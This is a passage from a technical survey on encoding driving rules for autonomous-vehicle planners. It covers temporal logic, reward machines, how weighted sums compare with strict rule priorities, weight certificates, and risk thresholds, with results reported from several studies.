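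One remedy is to include past observations in the input, but a rule that covers a long period then needs a very large input. Simple flags, such as "has visited A", take much less space but work only for some formulas. A reward for satisfying the whole formula also arrives late, because it is often unclear until the end whether the car has complied.

Meng and colleagues address the delay by choosing a time for each goal, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and rewarding progress towards the next one. In five simulated environments, including a drone and a four-legged robot but no cars, their method improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best alternative. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms: distance to the current goal, goals completed, overall success and violated constraints. The designer therefore still has to set weights to teach the task, even though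 the formula defines it.

Finally, the designer must decide whether to maximize expected robustness or the chance of compliance. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a system can have high expected robustness while often breaking the rule. For example, one car might always pass cyclists with 10 cm more room than the law requires, while another leaves 2 metres more than required on 70% of passes and 1 metre too little on the other 30%. The second car has the higher expected robustness, 1.1 metres against 0.1, even though only the first always obeys the law.

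Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximize the chance that the car obeys the rules. This objective ignores how serious the violations are, so a car that exceeds the speed limit by 10 m/s on 1% of trips would rank above one that exceeds it by 0.1 m/s on 2%.

### Looking beyond the planning horizon

Huang and colleagues used robustness to train a car for German motorways, aiming to anticipate violations that a short plan misses. For example, when a car is overtaking a long truck while approaching a "no overtaking" sign, a planner that looks two seconds ahead does not detect the coming violation until the car no longer has room to move back to the right.

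In the usual actor-critic method, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the total future reward. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with an ordinary planner, which generates feasible, collision-free trajectories two seconds long. The critic's prediction becomes part of the quantity the planner minimizes, so the planner can account for what is likely to happen after those two seconds.

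They used 100 scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no "no overtaking" signs, so the researchers placed one in each scene. They trained the critic on three rules, with a separate phase of 20,000 steps for each: safe distance, no overtaking where a sign forbids it, and a simplified version of the rule about driving faster on the right. The reward weighted robustness at 10 and progress at 8. Without the progress term, the predicted value of a position fell as the car neared its destination, because fewer steps remained to earn rewards.

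The critic learned to predict about 90% of the variation in total reward for the safe-distance rule. Its predictions for the rule about driving faster on the right were unstable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex interactions between vehicles. In a test with a sign at 300 metres, the critic's value began to fall at about 230 metres, while a planner without learning reacted at about 250 metres. The value fell sooner in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car in the left lane needs more time to move over. Some or all of the critic's earlier reaction may come from its longer detection range, since its input covered 100 metres and the planner could detect signs only 50 metres ahead.

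The study reports predicted values and average rewards, but not how often cars broke the rules with and without the critic. The results are evidence that a critic can learn to predict some violations, but they don't yet show that the cars comply more often. The critic's listed inputs also don't include when a cut-in began, so it can't determine whether the grace period is still running. Huang and colleagues ranked the rules in a rulebook, with safe distance first, but trained on each one separately and didn't test a case where they conflict. They suggest using weights to combine critics for different goals.

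### A reward machine with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues give the learner a structured memory by converting an STL formula into a reward machine, a program that tracks progress through the formula and issues the rewards. In one of their examples, a system that leaves a target region must return within one unit of time. The machine starts a clock when the system leaves and uses it to check whether the system returns in time. The grace period after a cut-in has a similar form, so a reward machine could track it with a clock that starts when the cut-in begins.

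The learner receives the clock readings and the current stage of the formula along with its ordinary observations, so it doesn't need the full history. The machine gives a reward in acceptable stages and none in the others. Near the boundary of a condition, the reward changes gradually, as though the measurement were slightly uncertain, which encourages the learner to keep a margin.

The experiments used five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand, and none involved driving. In each task, one measured position had to go above 3 and later below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 time steps of visiting either target. Bozkurt and colleagues trained every method for 400,000 steps and repeated the training five times. For comparison, they used robustness as the reward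 and gave the learner either the last 5, 50 or 500 measured positions, or a neural network with its own memory.

On the easier version, systems trained with the reward machine quickly reached 100% compliance. They did better than the alternatives on every task except one with a robotic arm, where some alternatives were competitive. On the harder version, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine reached full or nearly full compliance. The results support the claim that explicit clocks help with time limits, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the clocks, because the alternatives also had a different reward. Bozkurt and colleagues replaced negative robustness with zero before averaging, so their average robustness doesn't show how serious the remaining violations were.

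They prove that a system with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. But reaching exactly 1 requires the full reward at every step, and a system normally earns nothing while it is still working toward an "eventually" task. Its total therefore stays below 1 even if it always completes the task, and the proof gives no guarantee. The machine's memory is also limited to a fixed number of entries, 50 in the experiments, and it treats any further requirement as a failure. A car in dense traffic might have to track many vehicles and several rules at once.

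### RSS as a set of STL formulas

Engineers can also use STL to check the assumptions behind a safety proof. The RSS proof for following another car assumes that the rear car brakes at the required rate after its response time. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) ask how to establish this for a real car in different weather and on different roads. They wrote RSS requirements as STL formulas so that existing tools can test a detailed simulation or recorded driving against them.

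A proper response is natural to express in temporal logic because it lasts until the distance is safe again. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a "release" operator, which requires one condition to hold until another ends the obligation. Unlike "until", it doesn't require the second condition ever to occur. They work through two driving scenarios in detail and cover the RSS rules on following distance and sideways distance, but not those on right of way or limited visibility.

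They then applied formulas for these rules to recordings of human drivers from the CommonRoad collection. Checking was efficient even in heavy traffic, and the drivers didn't often break the rules. This is some evidence against the objection that RSS is too cautious for ordinary roads, but the result assumes fast reactions. A longer assumed response time would increase the required distance, so drivers who complied in this test could easily fail.

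*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) presents a related set of rules that prevent collisions if everyone follows them, and gives preliminary evidence that the rules aren't overly cautious.

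## Can weights reproduce strict priorities?

Most optimization software minimizes a single number, so an engineer who wants a planner to respect a ranking of rules might keep the weighted sum and put very large weights on the important rules. Whether this works depends on how finely the violation scores can vary and on the form of the penalty.

### A finite list of trajectories

If the planner compares a finite list of trajectories, large enough weights always reproduce a lexicographic order. Suppose avoiding a collision ranks above staying inside the line, and four trajectories have the (collision, line-crossing) violation scores (0, 2), (0, 3), (0, 300) and (1, 0). If line crossing has a weight of 1, any collision weight above 300 gives the right order. With a collision weight of 301, the totals are 2, 3, 300 and 301.

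With more rules, the engineer sets the weights in order, starting with the lowest-priority rule. Each weight must be large enough that the smallest difference on its rule outweighs the largest combined difference on all the rules below. If collision scores could differ by as little as 0.01, the collision weight in the example would have to exceed 30,000.

A longer list can contain smaller differences, which require larger weights. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any two trajectories, some weights rank the pair correctly, but notes that in general no fixed weights do so for every pair.

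### Continuous scores

Distances and speeds can take any value in a range, so there is no smallest difference. No formula that combines a trajectory's scores into a single number, by a weighted sum or any other method, can then reproduce the lexicographic order. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) proves this for motion planning.

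The standard argument uses two rules whose scores can each take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a function f assigned a number to every pair of scores, with lower numbers for better pairs.

1. Take any score x on the first rule. The pair (x, 0) beats (x, 1), so f(x, 0) is less than f(x, 1), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. Take a larger score x′ on the first rule. The pair (x, 1) beats (x′, 0), because the first rule decides. The whole interval for x therefore lies below the interval for x′.
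3. Every value of x then has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), and each contains a different one.
5. There are only countably many fractions, meaning that someone could list them one after another. The values of x from 0 to 1 are uncountable, so there are too few fractions for all the intervals, and f can't exist.

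*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) calls this result well known and adds that k reward functions can't represent a ranking of k + 1 continuous objectives. Merging even two levels of a long ranking therefore loses information.

The theorem matters less in a car because its computer stores every score with limited precision. Two 32-bit scores fit side by side in one 64-bit number that follows the lexicographic order exactly. However, that number jumps as the trajectory changes. Many solvers improve a trajectory in small steps by following the slope of the cost, and Penlington and colleagues note that these solvers can't handle such jumps.

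A planner also needs to find only the best trajectory, and a weighted sum can often do that even when it misranks many of the others.

### Linear and squared penalties

A one-variable example shows why the form of the penalty matters. Let x ≥ 0 be the size of a violation, and suppose each unit of violation gains one unit of performance. With a linear penalty of weight w, the planner minimizes wx − x. With a squared penalty, it minimizes wx² − x.

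| Weight w | Best x with a linear penalty | Best x with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | as large as possible | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0005 |

The linear cost equals (w − 1)x, so the best choice is x = 0 whenever w exceeds 1. The squared cost is lowest at x = 1/(2w), which is never zero. If x is the distance over a lane line in metres, a weight of 10 puts the car 5 cm over the line, and a weight of 1,000 puts it half a millimetre over.

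The difference comes from the slope at zero. For a violation of size x and a weight w, a linear penalty wx rises at the constant rate w, while a squared penalty wx² rises at the rate 2wx, which is zero when x is zero. A very small violation therefore adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, and the gain in performance outweighs it.

Half a millimetre has no practical importance, and in this example a large enough weight on the squared penalty can meet any tolerance an engineer sets. But very large weights make solvers numerically unstable. The linear penalty's weakness is that the weight needed to prevent a violation depends on the scene. If each unit of violation gained three units of performance, the weight would have to exceed 3, and a weight of 2 would no longer be enough.

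### Solving one problem per priority level

A planner can avoid these weights by solving a sequence of optimization problems. It first minimizes the score on the top rule. It then minimizes the score on the second rule among the trajectories that tied for best on the first, and continues down the ranking, with performance last. With three levels of rules plus performance, the planner solves four problems at every planning step. If the solver finds the true optimum each time, the result is the lexicographic winner.

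Penlington and colleagues object that this method is short-sighted, because the solver works on each rule without considering lower-ranked ones. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle equally well on either side, but a lane rule favours the left. The first problem might produce a trajectory on the right. The second problem can in principle switch to the left, since both sides tie on the top rule, but a solver that makes small adjustments would have to move the trajectory through the obstacle to get there.

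Their alternative, Lexicographic Descent, starts with a weighted sum in which the lower rules still have some influence. As the solver improves the trajectory, the weight on each lower level of rules shrinks towards zero relative to the weight on the level above. In the obstacle example, the lane rule could steer the car to the left before the rule's weight became negligible.

Penlington and colleagues prove that the new method converges to trajectories where no small change can improve the score on the top rule. The sequential method has the same guarantee. Neither proof shows that the planner reaches the lexicographic winner. The new method outperformed the sequential one in a driving case study. However, it needs rules whose scores change smoothly, so rules such as right of way at a stop sign require an approximation.

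Razzaq and colleagues do not use a combined score. Their planner builds a tree of possible motions and keeps several candidates in each region, whereas a standard planner keeps only the best-scoring one. It can handle two ranked objectives and treats scores on the higher-ranked one as equal if they are within a chosen tolerance. If the search runs long enough, it comes close to the lexicographically best motion.

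### Calculating valid weights

The sequential method can also serve as the reference for calculating weights. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, describe exactly which weights select the same trajectory as the sequential method. In model predictive control (MPC), a planner optimizes a short trajectory, drives the first part of it and then plans again.

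With a single rule, the condition can be shown on a plot where each trajectory is a point, with its violation score on the horizontal axis and its performance cost on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line with slope −w, and lower lines have lower totals. The lexicographic winner is the lowest of the leftmost points. Minimizing the weighted total selects it if and only if no achievable point lies below the line through it with slope −w. With several rules, the line becomes a flat surface whose tilt is set by the weights.

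The theory assumes that the problem is convex, which means that any weighted average of two possible trajectories is also possible, and its scores are no worse than the same weighted average of their scores. Driving often breaks this assumption. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths hits it. Torc's planner therefore replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the previous plan, and the proof covers only this approximate problem.

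With linear penalties and linear constraints, the weights that reproduce the strict priorities form a region with flat sides. A program can calculate that region and choose weights well inside it, which certifies that they are valid for this planning problem. In 1,000 random test problems, the calculated regions agreed with the results of solving each problem directly. With squared penalties, no finite weights reproduce the priorities exactly if breaking a rule slightly would improve performance.

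### Equal weights for unequal rules

Engineers commonly space their weights widely, for example 100:10:1 for safety, legal and comfort rules. An example in *Weight Certificates* shows that this is not always necessary. A planner chooses two quantities, each between 0 and 10. The top rule limits their sum to 8, and the second rule limits the first quantity to 3. Each unit of the first quantity adds two points of performance, and each unit of the second adds one.

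The lexicographic winner is 3 and 5. Any two weights above 1 select it, so both weights can be 2 even though one rule strictly outranks the other. The planner can satisfy both rules at once, so the weights only have to outweigh the gain in performance. The higher-ranked rule's weight would have to outweigh the lower-ranked rule's only if the rules conflicted.

Hajieghrary and colleagues used a rulebook of 25 rules in three tiers to calculate weights for 14 classes of driving scenario, and obtained usable weights for 11. The weights were equal in three of these classes and had a ratio of about 2:1:1 in six. The other two needed a much heavier safety weight, with ratios of 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1.

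The three weights are equal partly because of the method. Each is 50 million, in the middle of the permitted range of 1 to 100 million. The program searches for the point furthest from every boundary, including the ends of that range, so it returns the middle when almost any large weights would work. The result shows that equal weights are sufficient in those classes, but widely spaced weights may also work.

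The usual weights of 1,000, 100 and 10 set comfort at 10, but in two classes it had to be at least about 89. Multiplying all three weights by nine would meet that requirement without changing their ratio. The problem was that the comfort weight was too small compared with performance, and engineers can easily overlook this if they think only about the spacing between tiers.

### How long the weights stay valid

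The program must solve the lexicographic problem before it can calculate a certificate, so the certificate saves time only if the weights remain valid for later planning steps.

Weights that reproduce strict priorities at one moment seldom keep doing so. Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled 84 planning problems from the 14 classes, 2.5 seconds apart. No single set of weights was valid throughout any class, and the median lifetime was one sampling interval. They also checked one drive at every planning step, a tenth of a second apart, and found that only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step and none lasted longer than three steps.

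The likely cause is that different rules limit the car as the scene changes. For example, the speed limit may hold the car back until it catches up with a slower vehicle, and then the following distance limits it instead. In the drive sampled at every step, the set of limiting rules changed from one step to the next 140 times out of 143. The paper also reports two classes in which the set of limiting rules was stable and the calculated weights stayed valid at every sampled moment. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that no weights lasted throughout any class.

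Weights that are no longer exact might still produce similar driving. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested this in the nuPlan simulator, with five runs for each of the 11 scenario classes. Of the episodes in which the planner with calculated weights broke a high-priority legal rule, 46% matched an episode in the sequential planner's record, compared with 23% for the usual weights. These percentages measure resemblance to the sequential planner, not driving quality. When the researchers compared violations in order of priority, the calculated weights did better than the usual ones in five scenario classes and worse in four, with two ties.

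The weighted planner took a median of 1.14 seconds per step, compared with 10.85 seconds for the sequential planner. Both are prototypes and far too slow to plan ten times a second.

The researchers then added a monitor that switches to the sequential method when the pattern of satisfied and broken rules changes. It detected only 55% of the cases where the weights had stopped being valid, but still called for the sequential method on 35% of steps, above the 20% ceiling the researchers set beforehand.

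The planner with the monitor nevertheless beat the purely sequential one in nine of the 11 scenarios, tied in one and lost in one. The researchers treat this as exploratory because it falls just short of significance after they correct for three comparisons. A plausible explanation is that the planner looks only three seconds ahead, so following the priorities exactly at each step can leave the car in a worse position later. The exact method therefore isn't necessarily the best standard for a whole drive.

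### A real-time planner with widely spaced weights

Torc's real-time planner, W-SQP, gives up exactness for speed. Hajieghrary and colleagues sort nine families of rules into four tiers, and the planner adds up squared violations with weights of 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. The researchers chose squared penalties because these made the solver much more reliable.

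The weights allow a large violation of a lower-tier rule to outweigh a small violation of a higher-tier one. At a single time step, going 10 cm beyond the permitted road edge adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.1², or one million. Exceeding the speed limit, a rule one tier lower, by 3.2 m/s (11 km/h) adds about the same penalty. Exceeding it by 4 m/s adds 1.6 million, so the planner would choose the 10 cm violation instead if everything else were equal.

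The researchers tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, chosen mainly for their complexity. They compared it with a replay of the human driver and with two simpler planners, and scored all four on 16 safety and regulatory rules.

| Planner | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 93.7% |
| W-SQP | 93.6% |
| Planner that scores 15 candidate trajectories | 91.5% |
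| Reactive path-following controller | 91.8% |

W-SQP did worse than the human replay on some rules, by 2.9 percentage points on avoiding surfaces where cars can't drive, 2.3 on the speed limit and 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. Gains on other rules, such as following distance, made up for these losses in the average. A strict ranking would not allow such compensation between tiers.

The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. Limiting the solver's processing time to 90 milliseconds reduced the slowest solve to 104 milliseconds. The solver reached this limit on 11.9% of steps and returned the best trajectory it had found so far.

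Spacing the weights helped. Giving all four tiers the same weight of 10,000 increased the average shortfall against the human replay from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to 100 million increased it to 1.03 points, so large weights alone were not enough.

The two planners use different penalties, which explains the apparent conflict with the near-equal weights in the certificate paper. A linear penalty can eliminate a violation completely, while a squared penalty tends to leave a little of every violation that improves performance. The spacing of the weights then determines how the planner divides these remaining violations among the tiers.

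The relaxations in the planner's log follow the tiers only loosely. The planner relaxed the collision rule on 2.5% of steps and the road-edge rule on 4.9%, but the lower-ranked speed rule on only 1.6%. It relaxed the route rule, which is in the same tier as the speed rule, on about 17%.

### Packing intervals into one number

Halder and colleagues reproduce strict priorities exactly by returning to a finite set of scores. They divide the possible violations of each rule into numbered intervals and reserve 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, interval 1 might cover an excess of up to 2 km/h and interval 2 an excess of 2 to 10 km/h.

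Their example of the broken-down vehicle has three rules. Collision avoidance has the scores 0 and 1, progress has 0 to 6 and lane keeping has 0 to 3. The planner minimizes

total = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes it but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
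| Gets furthest along the road but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is an ordinary weighted sum with weights of 32, 4 and 1. It reproduces the ranking because the lower-priority scores have a maximum. Lane keeping can add at most 3, which is less than the 4 for one interval of progress. Progress and lane keeping together can add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision.

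The computer can do the multiplication by *bit-shifting*, which moves the digits of a binary number to the left. Each rule gets its own block of binary digits: one digit for collision, three for progress and two for lane keeping. The colliding trajectory totals 1 100 00 in binary, or 48. Anyone can read the three scores back from these digits, whereas a total of 48 from a typical weighted sum could come from many combinations of violations.

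The weights grow quickly as rules are added. Halder and colleagues tested 12 rules, with two possible scores for each of the top two and 32 for each of the others. The top weight is 2⁵¹, or more than two quadrillion, and the weighted total needs 52 bits, which fits in an ordinary 64-bit integer.

Because the total jumps from one whole number to another, a solver can't follow its slope. Halder and colleagues instead generate many random sequences of steering and acceleration, shift the search towards those with low totals, and narrow it over 20 rounds. With a finite number of samples, the solver may not find the best trajectory.

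### How intervals can reverse the order

Grouping scores into intervals can reverse the order of two trajectories. In the example, the trajectory that gets furthest along the road has a slightly better progress score than the one with a total of 6, so a lexicographic order on the original scores would rank it higher. But both progress scores fall in the same interval, so the two are ranked by lane keeping instead, which puts the trajectory with a total of 6 ahead.

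Halder and colleagues often want to ignore small differences in score, because with exact scores (3.005, 100) beats (3.006, 2). Wide intervals prevent such results, but they also let the planner break an important rule more than necessary. In a simplified test with eight ranked rules and 10,000 random scenarios, finer intervals brought the results closer to the exact lexicographic optimum.

Small differences still matter when they cross the boundary between two intervals. With the speed intervals above, excesses of 0.1 and 1.9 km/h count as equal, but excesses of 1.9 and 2.1 km/h do not.

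An engineer could instead treat any two speed scores within 1 km/h of each other as equal, but comparing trajectories in pairs this way can create a cycle. Suppose three trajectories have speed and comfort scores of (0, 2), (0.8, 1) and (1.6, 0), where lower is better. The second beats the first on comfort, the third beats the second on comfort, and the first beats the third on speed, so the planner has no best choice. Fixed intervals can't produce such a cycle, because each trajectory gets a single total.

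### Driving results and solve times

Halder and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated junction where the car had to turn left while an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved right to let the ambulance pass and then returned to its lane. When another driver cut in, the car braked hard and followed that driver through the junction.

They also compared the method with sequential optimization, which solves one problem per rule, in 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Planning took an average of 0.38 seconds with the packed total and 4.9 seconds with sequential optimization. Sequential optimization found no feasible solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced trajectories of nearly the same quality.

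The high failure rate probably has much to do with the solver. Halder and colleagues used random sampling for both methods, and the sequential version discarded every sample that fell short of the best score already found on a higher-priority rule. A solver that handles constraints differently might fail less often. The packed total is still too slow for this setup, because the planner updates its trajectory every 0.2 seconds of simulated time and takes almost twice that long to calculate each update.

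### What remains of the dispute

Engineers can now derive weights from a priority order. Halder and colleagues enforce strict priorities exactly, using a weighted sum and a limit on the number of scores each rule can have. Critics of weighted sums are right that hand-tuned weights don't reliably enforce such priorities, as the short-lived certificates show.

Choosing the width of each interval requires judgement. If an engineer makes the first speed interval 2 km/h wide, the planner will exceed the speed limit by 1.9 km/h instead of 0.1 km/h whenever this improves compliance with a lower-ranked rule by one interval. The engineer has therefore allowed a trade-off between the two rules, but only within that interval. The width is easier to review than a weight because a lawyer can judge whether 2 km/h is reasonable without knowing the scale of any other rule.

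Weights have a more serious problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one trajectory carries a 1% chance of a collision and otherwise complies with every rule, while another is certain to score 1 on lane keeping. If the planner averages the totals from Halder and colleagues' example, the first trajectory scores 1% of 32, or 0.32, and the second scores 1. The planner would risk a crash to stay in its lane, even though the same weights rank any certain collision last.

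Designers could avoid this by averaging each rule's score separately and then comparing the averages in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides a theory for this kind of choice by extending expected utility, the theory behind averaging a single score, to ranked lists of scores. It identifies when a single reward can't capture someone's preferences. It also shows that, under its assumptions, there is a fixed way of acting that is best from every starting point, as there is with ordinary rewards.

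But averaging makes the scores continuous again, because a probability of collision can take any value from 0 to 1. A planner that compared these probabilities exactly would cross any number of lane lines to reduce the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. To encode the probabilities in a single number, the designer would have to divide them into intervals too, and decide how small a risk of collision counts as zero.

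## Should a higher rule always win?

Strict priority lets a negligible gain on a higher rule outweigh any loss on the rules below it. Suppose a rulebook ranks clearance above delay and requires 1.5 metres of clearance from parked vehicles. The car can pass a van at 1.40 metres, or take a five-minute detour past another van at 1.41 metres. Under the rulebook, the car must take the detour because it gives one centimetre more clearance.

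Defenders reply that some goods should not be traded at all. In a weighted sum, enough saved time outweighs an injury, which is hard to accept when the passengers save the time and a pedestrian suffers the injury. Manas and Paschke (2026) make the engineering version of this argument in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, where they say that the planner can trade safety for progress if every rule is only a penalty.

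This reply supports strict priority at the top of a rulebook, where people may get hurt. It gives much weaker support for strict priority between lane keeping and comfort, and it doesn't justify the detour. Defenders can add that the detour results from comparing clearance too finely. If the planner treated differences of less than 10 cm as ties, it would choose between the routes by delay and take the direct one.

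### Treating near-ties as ties

Such a tolerance can make preferences circular, as the speed and comfort scores did in the previous section. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, and a car has three possible trajectories past a van. The clearance score is how far the car falls short of the required clearance, in units of 10 cm, and differences under 1 count as ties.

| Trajectory | Clearance score | Seconds over the line |
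|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1 |
| Narrow | 1.2 | 0 |

Narrow beats Middle and Middle beats Wide on lane keeping, but Wide beats Narrow on clearance, so the preferences form a cycle. A smaller tolerance doesn't prevent this, because clearance scores of 0, 0.6t and 1.2t produce the same cycle for any tolerance t.

Fixed intervals remove the cycle, but the order then depends on where the edges are. With edges at 0, 1 and 2, Wide and Middle share an interval, and the order from best to worst is Middle, Wide, Narrow. If the engineer moves the edges to 0.5 and 1.5, Middle and Narrow share an interval, and the order becomes Wide, Narrow, Middle, so Middle drops from first to last. The ranking also still changes abruptly wherever a tiny difference crosses an edge, as with the speed intervals in the previous section.

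A planner could instead find the largest clearance available, keep every trajectory whose clearance is within 10 cm of that, and choose the one that keeps to the lane best. This also avoids the cycle, and it selects Middle. But if an oncoming car then blocks Wide, Middle has the largest clearance and Narrow is within 10 cm of it. The planner switches to Narrow, so the car passes closer to the van even though the blocked trajectory wasn't the one it had chosen.

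A weighted sum has neither problem, since a small change in clearance always changes the total by a small amount. Tolerances make strict priority more sensible in most cases, but they also make some decisions near the tolerance limits arbitrary.

### When every option carries some risk

Near-ties matter most for collisions. Two estimates of crash probability are almost never exactly equal, so a top rule that compares them decides nearly every choice, and the lower rules have almost no effect.

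If each reduction in speed on a clear road slightly lowered the estimated chance of a crash, the car would keep slowing down until it crawled, because no amount of progress could make up for the added risk of going faster. The estimates are also uncertain. If they can be wrong by one in a million and two trajectories differ by one in a billion, the car's choice between them effectively depends on prediction errors.

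Yet someone can believe that no convenience makes up for hitting a pedestrian and still drive to the shops. They put avoiding unacceptable risks first and use other considerations to choose among acceptable ones. A planner that works this way needs a numerical threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

### Risk measures and thresholds

Wongpiromsarn puts that number into the rulebook itself. In a risk-aware rulebook, each rule has a threshold for the largest acceptable risk as well as the risk measure described earlier. The planner compares trajectories on their excess risk,

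e = max(0, q − γ),

where q is the risk and γ the threshold. Any risk at or below the threshold has an excess of zero, so lower rules can decide. Above it, the planner applies strict priority to the excess.

Suppose a car's rules are, in order of priority, to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and arrive on time. The car is about to pass a parked van, and the collision risk is the probability of a crash.

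| Trajectory | Crashes per million passes | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, stay in lane | 5 | 0 m | 0 s |
| Slow down, stay in lane | 0.8 | 0 m | 3 s |
| Keep speed, cross the line | 0.2 | 0.5 m | 0 s |

With a threshold of zero, the car crosses the line, because that has the lowest crash risk. With a threshold of one in a million, slowing down and crossing the line both comply with the collision rule. The car then slows down, because crossing the line would break the lane-keeping rule. With a threshold of ten in a million, all three options comply with the collision rule, so the car stays in its lane and keeps its speed. The threshold therefore changes the car's behaviour even when the ranking of the rules stays the same.

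Whether a trajectory stays within its threshold also depends on the risk measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For example, in 20 simulated merges, the car behind might have to brake at 1 m/s² in 18 cases, 3 m/s² in one and 5 m/s² in one. The mean is 1.3 m/s², the CVaR for the worst 10% is 4 m/s², and the worst case is 5 m/s². With a threshold of 2.75 m/s², the merge complies on the mean but not on CVaR or the worst case.

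Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons can't form a cycle. The threshold stays the same whichever trajectories the planner compares, so each trajectory has a single excess over the threshold for each rule. The excess also rises smoothly from zero. But strict priority returns once a risk passes the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a trajectory with a crash risk of 1.01 in a million loses to one with a risk of 1.00 in a million, however they compare on the lower rules. If all the options exceed the threshold, even the smallest differences in risk again outweigh the lower rules.

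Below the threshold, the collision rule ignores differences in risk that people may care about. A car would accept 0.99 crashes per million passes instead of 0.01 to save a fraction of a second. A car that makes 50 such manoeuvres a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would crash about once in 55 years, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars would have a crash every two days. An engineer could reduce this problem by adding collision risk again lower in the rulebook, in a weighted sum with delay. The threshold would still rule out large risks, and the weights would discourage unnecessary small ones.

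### Thresholds in a motorway merge

Wongpiromsarn tested the approach on a simulated merge at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car had to move between two vehicles about 80 metres apart, whose drivers might respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, avoid making the rear driver brake hard, keep a three-second gap to both vehicles, and keep the ride comfortable. The planner used CVaR for every rule except comfort, which depended only on the car's own movement.

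The result depends heavily on the thresholds. Subtracting the vehicles' lengths leaves about 71 metres of space, or 4.7 seconds at that speed, so the car can't have three seconds on both sides unless another driver makes room. The rule allows a shortfall of two seconds, so a one-second gap complies. The collision threshold is 1.5 cm of overlap between vehicles, averaged over the worst cases. A few simulated merges could therefore end in contact without breaking the top rule.

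The starting trajectory complied with the collision and gap rules, but its risk on the rear-braking rule was 0.28 m/s² over the limit. The planner found one within the limit in less than a millisecond and moved on to the lower rules. It later found trajectories that required even less braking from the rear driver, but this gave them no advantage on that rule. The whole search took about 50 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to simulate the other drivers about 370 times. Wongpiromsarn expects a trained neural network to replace that simulation in practice, and the network's errors would then affect which trajectories appear to comply.

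### Hard rules with soft rules beneath them

Many planners use a simpler priority system with two levels. Hard rules remove unacceptable trajectories, and a weighted sum chooses among the rest. Wongpiromsarn shows that risk-aware rulebooks can express both this system and chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking a rule.

Manas and Paschke built a planner of this kind with rules in signal temporal logic (STL). Hard rules require the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from other road users, plus an allowance for their size, and to drive no faster than 25 m/s. Soft rules penalize clearances below 6 metres and speeds above 20 m/s, and encourage the car to give way at junctions and stay in its lane where passing is forbidden. When it is unclear whether another driver will yield, the planner looks for one trajectory that keeps the minimum distance in every predicted case.

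The researchers compared this hybrid with two reduced versions. The hard-only planner had no soft STL rules, while the soft-only planner could violate the minimum distance but incurred a penalty for doing so. Each of the three planners drove 300 simulated episodes, 50 in each of six scenarios. Success meant reaching the goal at a reasonable speed without a collision, a rule violation or a planning failure.

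| Planner | Success | Rule violations | Collisions | Average smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.9 m |
| Hard-only | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.4 m |
| Soft-only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 5.6 m |

Nearly all of the soft-only planner's failures happened in one scenario, a difficult left turn. The planner broke a rule in 38% of those trials and collided in 18%, which accounts for 19 of its 20 violations and all nine collisions. It succeeded every time in four of the other five scenarios. Soft penalties usually produced good driving, but failed when the conflict between progress and clearance was severe. This is evidence for a hard minimum distance, although Manas and Paschke didn't test whether heavier penalties would have prevented the failures.

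The soft rules improved clearance, but the results don't show that they made success more likely. The hybrid succeeded in only two more episodes than the hard-only planner. A slower version of the hybrid, which solved the same problem with redundant terms left in, succeeded in 97.0% of episodes. Differences in computing time alone can therefore change the success rate by more than two percentage points.

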